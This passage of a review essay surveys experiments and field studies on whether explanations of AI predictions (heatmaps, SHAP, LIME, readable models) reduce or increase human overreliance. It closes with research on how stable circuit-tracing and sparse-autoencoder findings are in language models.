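One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Clinicians could therefore see evidence of the bias, but showing them the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. The experiment found that explanations failed to correct overreliance, though people sometimes cite it as proof that explanations cause overreliance. The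 finding matters because American regulators had asked for explanations partly in the hope that clinicians would catch a model's errors.

Other medical evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with a SmoothGrad heatmap added. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

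Experiments from 2026 have mostly used explanations in ordinary language, and their results resemble Bansal's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.39). The data therefore fit a general rise in willingness to follow the model as well as they fit a benefit limited to correct advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which collected 6,400 decisions, people followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but were no more accurate.

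### Seeing every coefficient

All of these explanations could have misdescribed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this by showing people the model itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

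People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

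The last apartment in the first two experiments was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. When participants in the third experiment estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those shown the coefficients no longer did worse. The fourth experiment tested the idea directly on 800 new people, half of whom saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant among people who saw the message.

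Even an accurate chart can therefore do harm by drawing a loan officer's attention away from the application. She might study the bars for income and savings and overlook a typing error that lists the applicant as 19 years old with 30 years of credit history.

### Changing what the explanation contains

Comparing an explanation with no explanation can show whether the explanation makes people overtrust the model, but testing whether people overtrust the explanation itself requires some explanations to be better than others. The experiments by Jabbour et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. varied only whether people saw an explanation. Bansal et al. also compared LIME's highlights with highlights a researcher had chosen to be convincing. For beer reviews, 53 percent of people rated the researcher's highlights useful, compared with 38 percent for LIME's, but the researcher's highlights did not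 lead to significantly better decisions.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some people random numbers instead of attributions. Their 796 online participants each made ten choices between two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants saw a bar chart for each model and had to pick the model that would be more accurate in practice. The test listings all came from New York, so the New York model was the right choice. The charts looked the same whether they showed SHAP values, the coefficients of a ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of simple linear model), or random numbers. The study used a dense set of 19 numerical features and a sparse set with eight more, most of them yes-or-no columns.

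| Source of the bars | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars contain no information, so 60.2 percent is surprising. The screen also showed each model's error on the listing, and Dinu and colleagues think people who couldn't interpret the bars picked the model with the smaller error. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the accuracy of people shown random bars. Compared with random bars, SHAP raised accuracy by about three points on the dense data and nine on the sparse data, while ridge coefficients lowered it by 13.5 points on the sparse data. The listing people saw affected their accuracy more than almost any other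 factor, so ten other listings might have produced a different ranking of the explanation methods.

The comparison with the placebo shows how little of the useful information in a real attribution these readers picked up. No group chose between models without a chart, so the experiment can't show how much readers trusted the random bars. It also doesn't measure overreliance, because nobody had to accept or reject a prediction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that would fill both gaps. Analysts review real cases, some without explanations. When there is an explanation, the screen looks the same each time, and only the version of the Shapley value used to compute the numbers changes.

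*Fool Me Once?* (2024) scored the correctness of explanations separately from the correctness of the advice in a simulated clinical setting. When the advice was wrong but the explanation contained comparatively correct statements, people were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the advice than when they had no explanation. When the advice was wrong, people who read written explanations were also 6.2 percent less accurate than those who saw a heatmap.

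According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), three earlier studies directly manipulated whether explanations were correct. In one, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, particularly if they weren't experts. In another, on architectural styles, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse afterwards on their own. The explanations in these studies were wrong about the picture rather than about the model.

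*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) provides the clearest sign that people overtrust attributions themselves. Altered attribution scores shifted people towards less fair decisions, and most of them noticed nothing unusual. A survey of professionals that used manipulated charts also suggests overtrust.

### A heatmap that lowered trust

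Explanations don't always make people more trusting. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), online participants reviewed a queue of headlines, half of them false, and passed on 12 that they believed. They had help from a fake-news detector that judged 75 percent of the stories in the queue correctly. Depending on their group, they could also see a heatmap of important words, charts of how much each related article and source had counted, or both. At the end, they estimated the detector's accuracy.

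| What people could see | Estimated accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 53.1% | about 0.70 |
| Word heatmap | 45.6% | 0.51 |
| Article and source charts | 58.7% | about 0.70 |
| All explanations | 50.4% | about 0.70 |

Mohseni and colleagues interpret the low figures for the heatmap as a success. In their view, people saw that the detector relied on keywords, considered that a weak basis for judging news, and adjusted their trust.

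The fall in agreement is large and statistically significant, but it is a doubtful improvement. All four groups thought the detector much less accurate than it was, and the heatmap group underestimated it the most. If that group had judged every story in the queue, agreeing with the detector on only 51 of 100 would have meant rejecting at least 24 correct predictions. A story also counted as agreement only if the person had opened the prediction, so some of the fall may come from people who stopped opening predictions. Without separate figures for the detector's right and wrong predictions, we can't tell whether overreliance fell more than useful reliance did. The experiment does show that not every explanation makes people more likely to follow predictions.

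### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found better evidence that explanations can help. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, it saves no effort, so people may as well accept the answer. They say most earlier experiments used explanations of this kind.

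One study tested 731 people for overreliance on a simulated AI, using mazes with four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some groups it also highlighted its path, which always crossed a wall when the exit was wrong. With four exits, someone guessing at random matches a wrong prediction only 25 percent of the time, so overreliance is easier to detect than in a yes-or-no task.

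The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. In 50 by 50 mazes, which take a lot of work to solve by eye, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. When the path was instead written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. The researchers then made mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong predictions each, so the true rate could still be several percent. In a separate experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

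A study of chatbots that analyse data had a result consistent with this account. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people could open a citation to see the steps behind a claim. They rated false claims as less accurate when given citations than when given no explanation or the program code, which contains the same steps but is harder to read. The experiment measured what people thought of the claims but didn't ask them to make decisions.

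Feature attributions don't let people verify an answer the way the highlighted maze path does. The path shows the whole solution, so anyone who finds a wall it crosses knows that the answer is wrong. Given a chart with savings −0.14 and income −0.09, the loan officer can check that the applicant's savings are recorded correctly, but she can't check the −0.14 without running the model, and even a correct −0.14 doesn't tell her whether the applicant would repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that attributions will seldom reduce overreliance, which is what most of the experiments with LIME and heatmaps found.

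People may not want to use explanations to check a model's reasoning. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the model's information, about 5 percent mentioned using the explanation for this purpose, while 9 percent said that the explanation had helped them skim the text faster.

### Presence, felt understanding and prior belief

Besides effort, researchers have proposed several psychological causes. The simplest is that an explanation's mere presence reassures people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, quotes an earlier study's conclusion that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" without judging each one on its content. If so, even a useless explanation should raise overreliance compared with none. The maze experiment tested this only partly, because its written directions were harder to use than the highlighted path but not useless.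 They didn't raise overreliance. Content also mattered in other experiments. Mohseni's heatmap lowered agreement while the charts didn't, and in the experiment on persuasive explanations, the most strongly worded explanations seemed to produce less reliance than neutral ones. An explanation's presence therefore can't be the whole cause, though it may still have an effect where people have little reason to read closely.

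Another possibility is that explanations make people feel they understand more than they do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the model's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence significantly, but their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 percent. Mohseni and colleagues found a similar gap. In the heatmap group, 63.5 percent of people correctly described the detector as relying on keywords, compared with 17.9 percent of those who saw only predictions. Yet when they had to predict its output for a new headline, they were right 54.7 percent of the time, barely above chance and slightly worse than people without explanations. Knowing what kind of information a model uses is not enough to predict its output. These experiments show that felt and actual understanding can differ, but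 neither proves that feeling they understand makes people accept wrong predictions.

People may also accept an explanation because it fits what they already believe. The ideal test would keep the wrong prediction fixed and randomly vary how sensible the explanation looks. *Fool Me Once?* approximated this by comparing explanations with higher and lower correctness scores, and found that sound-looking reasons made wrong advice more convincing. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people rated explanations from Integrated Gradients as less helpful than ones written by humans but performed best with them, possibly because the less convincing highlights made them examine the answer. Across that experiment, people who trusted the AI more did worse.

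Many clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did not reject a pneumonia diagnosis whose heatmap highlighted the bones, so an explanation's fit with prior belief does not by itself decide whether people follow a prediction. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is in the lungs must also realise that highlighted bones mean the model is using the wrong evidence, and that the percentage beside the heatmap therefore deserves little trust.

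## Interviews, surveys and field studies of people who use attributions at work

Most of the laboratory experiments recruited members of the public, who had little at stake beyond a small payment. People who work with models every day know their data and face the consequences of the results, so they might use attributions more carefully. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists do.

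The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about the problems they regularly ran into. They then built six such problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Eleven people from a large technology company explored the data and the model in a programming notebook. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself rather than a post hoc explanation. Everyone received a printed tutorial and answered questions aimed at each problem.

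| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | A tenth of high earners had their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Question: would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
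| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours came in groups such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Question: how would you improve the model, given 20 of its errors? | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, under generous marking that counted any mention of confusion or a need for more testing. They could recognise two of the problems, outdated data and too few cases, from the questions alone. The other four were flaws in the data that the charts could help reveal, and participants noticed these in only 11 of 44 opportunities, an average of one per person. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

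One participant saw that an age of 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed that the model had learned to associate an age of 38 with higher income, but the participant took this quirk of the model for a fact about income. Another participant checked SHAP's result for age with a statistical test on the same altered data, got the same answer and was satisfied. Both overtrusted the data and the model, and a more faithful attribution would not have helped them.

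Several participants relied on the software's reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another admitted they didn't fully understand SHAP values but carried on because the package was popular. A third trusted the tool more because no other software they had used offered such charts. Two people instead largely stopped using the charts, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores. Everyone did the exercise with a tool, so it can't show whether the charts caused people to miss problems.

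### Charts with scrambled feature names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. People who saw the scrambled charts were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, but less confident that the model was.

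A strange chart can mean that the model is strange or that the chart is wrong. Here the chart was wrong, but these participants mostly lowered their opinion of the model. This suggests that trained people overtrust the attribution itself, which the notebook exercise could not show. But the participants had little chance to discover the error, because they couldn't run the model and the survey showed them only fixed charts and the results of earlier commands.

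About two thirds of participants rated the model as ready to deploy, and scrambling the charts did not significantly change these ratings. Many relied on the model's accuracy figures and their own experience. Others invented an explanation to fit the chart. One person with a scrambled SHAP chart argued that a college education, a full-time private-sector job and marriage pointed to a high income, which "makes actual sense". Only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the scores on a chart for a single prediction measured, and 54.6 percent did not understand them at all, many of whom thought the scores were the model's predictions.

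GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, with less effort and more confidence. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. Kaur and colleagues count this in favour of GAMs. The comparison is imperfect because the SHAP charts explained a different model of similar accuracy. Still, it suggests that a directly readable model makes errors easier to notice.

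More experienced people gave lower deployment ratings. The paper calls the link between experience and doubt about the explanations strong, but the correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. People who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence had some basis.

The deployment ratings had no consequences, and a partial replication at a bank produced much lower ones. For the master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) gave ten data scientists at ING a similar exercise using records of home equity loans. They noticed two problems on average and rated their understanding at 4.9 out of 7, but rated their likelihood of deploying the model at only 2.85. They said its accuracy was too low, the charts were unclear, or they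 wanted to consult colleagues on the business side. Nine of the ten noticed the missing values, compared with four of the eleven in the original exercise, perhaps because credit data was closer to their own work. The thesis supports the finding that data scientists miss most planted problems, but not the finding that they are ready to deploy the model anyway. Their reluctance may have had more to do with the model's accuracy than with a critical reading of the charts.

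### Settling for a good-enough answer

Neither study had a comparison group without explanation tools. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included one in an experiment with 119 practitioners. They reused the census data, with two planted errors, and asked the practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The control group had no ready-made charts but could write code and use hints and links to software. The other groups had fixed charts or an interactive dashboard.

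| Ready-made tool | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (GAM) | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool (SHAP) | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The loss of accuracy was 17 percentage points, more than a quarter of the control group's score, though the paper summarises it as 17 percent. Kaur and colleagues explain it by bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and attention stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. People can get such an answer quickly from a chart. The researchers had hoped that interactive features would make people think harder, but the dashboards only took more effort to use. Experience with machine learning didn't prevent people from settling for a quick answer. Those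 who scored higher tended to be less confident.

The scores are also consistent with guessing. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would give 40 percent. All four groups with tools came within five points of that. In the SHAP group, 26 percent of answers were the fully accurate option, 55 percent were one of the three plausible options (one of which also counted as correct) and 19 percent were the plainly wrong one. Guessing would give 20, 60 and 20 percent. People who settle for a plausible answer should pick the plainly wrong one less often than this group did, so many of its members may have clicked through the questions.

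The experiment shows that people given ready-made charts did less work, but not that attributions are worse than no attributions, because members of the control group could calculate feature importance themselves and the hint for one question contained an explanation chart. People could easily check the paths in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, whereas the census charts gave people something to read instead of investigating the data.

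### One ranking from thousands of attributions

Data scientists often want to know which features matter to a model overall. To show this, the SHAP library ranks features by their average absolute attribution over the training data. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten experienced users, all of whom used rankings of this kind. The team shares four members with the 2020 study and also includes Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP.

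An average can hide the difference between a feature that matters a little to everyone and one that matters a lot to a few. In a model of the census data, capital gains ranked above weekly hours by average absolute attribution (0.73 versus 0.43), but hours were among the top three features for 34 percent of people and capital gains for only 20 percent. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution, because a few people had extreme values. All of these rankings are correct, since each measures a different aspect of the same attributions.

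Seven of the ten users then saw the standard ranking, followed by four rankings side by side. They became less sure that they understood the model, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust. Some used the differences to look for problems. One person working with health survey data found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is unrealistically low. Participants worried about the time such comparisons would take. Okeson and colleagues treat the added uncertainty as an improvement, which is plausible, but they did not test whether people understood the model better. Everyone also saw the standard ranking first, so some of the new insights may have come from looking longer.

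### Attributions as arguments between colleagues

People who produce attributions at work are often trying to convince someone else. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. The paper distinguishes between people who build models, people who look for faults in them and people who use the results. These colleagues often used explanations to build trust with each other as well as trust in the model. In Baghele's preliminary interviews at ING, one data scientist described showing important features to the business side so that they could see that the results made sense.

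A chart used in this way succeeds if colleagues find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The risk of misleading them grows if the data scientist has already chosen between conflicting methods by reputation or intuition, as did many of the people Krishna and colleagues interviewed and surveyed. By the time the chart reaches a manager, it may have been checked several times for plausibility but never for faithfulness. Interviews are a good way to discover uses like these, which researchers might not think to test, but they can't show how often a misleading chart leads to a bad decision, especially when researchers find their interviewees through acquaintances, as Hong and colleagues did.

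In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts in industrial process control consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommended settings. The developers responded by putting a one-sentence recommendation first, rounding the figures and leaving out the raw SHAP values. These changes make the output easier to use but remove the numbers that a sceptical engineer might want to check.

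### Fraud analysts

Researchers can test whether attributions improve decisions at work by having specialists do their normal job with and without attributions, but few trials do this well. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise two earlier trials that reported benefits. In one, by Lundberg and colleagues (2018), five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with no help. None of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the whole improvement.

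The other trial, by Jesus and colleagues in 2021, did include a condition with only the model's score. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed purchases from an online shop and were significantly more accurate with explanations. But half the purchases in the trial were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in the shop's normal review queue. The trial also treated all mistakes as equally costly and did not let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, which they could normally do.

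These simplifications can reverse a result. Suppose explanations lead an analyst to catch 10 more of every 100 frauds but also to block 5 more of every 100 honest purchases. Accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points if half of all purchases are fraudulent, but falls by 2.75 points if 15 percent are. The change could still save money in the second case, because Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that a missed fraud costs the shop three times the purchase price and a blocked honest purchase 0.8 times.

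They repeated the trial with the same three analysts, the real fraud rate, these costs and the option to pass cases on. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. Explanations listed six features, coloured green if they pointed towards an honest purchase and red if they pointed towards fraud. Two conditions were placebos, whose explanations listed random or obviously irrelevant features, such as the seconds in a timestamp. The table gives lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

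| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
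| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the three explainers significantly changed lost revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for models built from trees, slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. These times include a ten-minute penalty for every case passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 6 of TreeSHAP's 16 extra seconds. Analysts said they were sure of their decision more often when they had explanations, by more than 10 percentage points.

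The costs matter because a policy can do well in the accuracy column and still let through every fraud. Approving every purchase would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

The trial is better at ruling out a large benefit than a small one. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so chance could explain the drop in frauds caught from 49 to about 40 percent, or could hide a modest improvement. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explainer and the placebos last. Practice may have made them more confident with explanations than with the score alone, and quicker to ignore the useless features at the end. The small number of analysts matters less for this shop, because these three were the only ones available for the job.

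The analysts rated the information much lower when it included random or irrelevant features, whereas the data scientists in the 2020 survey found scrambled explanations as reasonable as real ones. The analysts knew what fraud looks like and could easily recognise the irrelevant features as useless. Even so, their decisions were about equally good with real and placebo explanations.

In 2026, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reported results from a larger group of 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on subjects such as fraud, credit and maternal health. None of the eight versions of the Shapley value made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations made them more confident. Scores for faithfulness and for concentrating on a few features did not reliably predict which explanations people found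 clear. Sérgio Jesus led the 2021 trial, which reported a benefit, and co-authored both later studies, which did not find one, so the three trials are not fully independent.

The 2026 paper treats increased confidence without increased accuracy as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the result, because people can feel surer without following more wrong predictions. The extra confidence would do harm if it stopped reviewers from asking for a second opinion, but in the trial by Amarasinghe and colleagues, explanations had no significant effect on how often analysts asked for one. Both trials are consistent with Bansal and colleagues' finding that adding explanations to a prediction does not make people more accurate overall.

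### Employment counsellors

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors used a model that rated newly unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. At three job centres, 79 counsellors saw the rating, the risk score and six features chosen by SHAP, while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the rating and the score. All could replace the model's rating with their own. The experiment ran on real cases from October 2019 to June 2020, and the researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021.

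Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature about which their beliefs conflicted with the model. Wan and colleagues argue that the conflict draws attention to that feature and away from the rest of the case. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), reports that explanations which confirmed a counsellor's views raised confidence without good reason. The laboratory studies mostly stressed the danger of explanations that look sensible, but in this experiment surprising ones also did harm.

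The display may have contributed to the problem. For a high-risk rating, counsellors saw only the six features that raised the risk most, and for a low-risk rating only those that lowered it. They therefore did not see features that pushed the other way, even when those features had a strong effect.

The researchers assigned whole job centres to SHAP or to the comparison group, so the experiment has only six independent units for measuring SHAP's overall effect. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if SHAP had no effect, all three SHAP centres would do worse than the other three one time in 20. The finding about conflicting beliefs also compares different kinds of cases, and people whose files contain such features may be harder to assess. Still, few other studies have checked counsellors' or clinicians' real decisions against what later happened.

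### What clinicians say about SHAP

Medical papers often evaluate attributions by asking clinicians for their opinion. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this a strong validation of its approach but notes that the survey was not a clinical validation.

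Agreement from 11 of 12 cardiologists is compatible with anywhere from about 62 to nearly 100 percent of all cardiologists agreeing. A larger survey would narrow that range. But a survey in which cardiologists only rate reports can't show whether clinicians would accept wrong diagnoses, which Jabbour and colleagues tested in their experiment.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked cardiovascular professionals to compare three kinds of explanation in a prototype warning system for heart failure. They liked SHAP best but thought no single kind met their needs. They wanted SHAP for a quick view and counterfactuals for complicated cases. They expected to trust such a system gradually, through training and experience of its reliability. These preferences can guide design, but they are not evidence that SHAP leads to better treatment.

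*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more careful about what such a panel can show. Five clinicians from one institution gave its SHAP charts average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6 on seven questions, and the paper states that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. It also warns that the feature ranking could change with a different sample of patients. Five clinicians can still reveal that a chart is confusing. If three misread it, the developers should redraw it before testing it on clinical decisions.

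## Experiments on explanations of language models

A large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), wrote the heartbeat reports that the 12 cardiologists rated. Language models can write explanations, but they are also black boxes that need explaining. Attributions for the words of a prompt don't reveal how a model adds two numbers or why it refuses a request, so researchers also look inside it. Some trace a circuit (the internal parts that produce one behaviour). Others translate the model's activity into units that people can read, or ask a language model for an explanation in words.

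### Tracing a circuit

In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process it. Circuit tracing treats the connections between these parts as edges and scores each edge by intervening on it. Suppose the prompt is "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb. The software replaces the signal on one edge with the signal that "The books on the table" would have produced, and records how far the probability of a singular verb falls. The edges with the largest effects form the circuit. The second prompt has the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, so choosing a different one changes what the scores measure.

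Testing every edge takes too many runs, so researchers usually estimate each edge's effect from gradients. A common method, EAP-IG, averages gradients along a path between the two prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were verb agreement, working out which of two people receives something, and completing a date range with a later year. For GPT-2 small, they also computed exact effects. An edge's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its average. With a simpler gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The variation in exact effects comes from the model itself, and the additional variation in the gradient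 estimates is estimation error.

They then repeated the search on altered sets of prompts and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn at random from the same set | 0.561 | 44% |
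| New prompts of the same type | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two 24-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.56 share about 17 edges. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the task with years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each circuit disagreed with the model on only about 20 percent of inputs. This resembles model multiplicity, except that here several explanations fit one model. The lowest overlap was 0.071, on the task with two people, where circuits of nine and six edges shared a single edge. Both circuits disagreed with the model on 69 percent of inputs, so neither was a good explanation.

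Méloux and his co-authors want researchers to publish the average overlap over at least 100 redrawn datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that their measure counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor edges that vary.

### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) remove some of this instability with a newer method, described in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. EAP-IG gives every step on the path between the two prompts the same weight, even if the signal on an edge moves much further in some steps than in others. The newer method instead weights each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and tested four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from different samples overlapped at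 least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

When Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to sentence pattern. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model performs the same task in different ways. If so, the difference between the groups is real, and more samples won't remove it.

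That seems to conflict with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, probably because they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges. Such an average can be stable even if few individual prompts use the resulting circuit. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through its circuits needs to know how they work on individual prompts. In one case, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence favoured singular verbs in another.

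They also tested models trained with most of their weights at zero, which have smaller circuits. In these models, circuits for different wordings overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, by a comparable amount on one dataset, so the models may have been reusing the few parts they had left.

Some of the worst unfaithfulness scores come from small gaps between a circuit and the model, because the usual measure divides the gap by how much the model's own output changes when the prompt is changed. If changing the prompt moves the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is only 0.2 but the score is 20. For one prompt, the score was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one.

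### Learned features and random seeds

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the model's activity in more readable units. It converts a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original:

$$\hat h = Wz+b$$

Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a learned feature, which might be active on adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". A learned feature is a pattern inside the model, unlike the input features of a credit model. Each learned feature's column of $W$ gives its direction in activation space.

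These features depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed, which they shouldn't if they were the model's true building blocks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the small model Pythia 160M, changing only the seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions were within about 46 degrees of each other in both the encoder and the decoder. They found that 42 percent were shared, compared with 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a larger autoencoder. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

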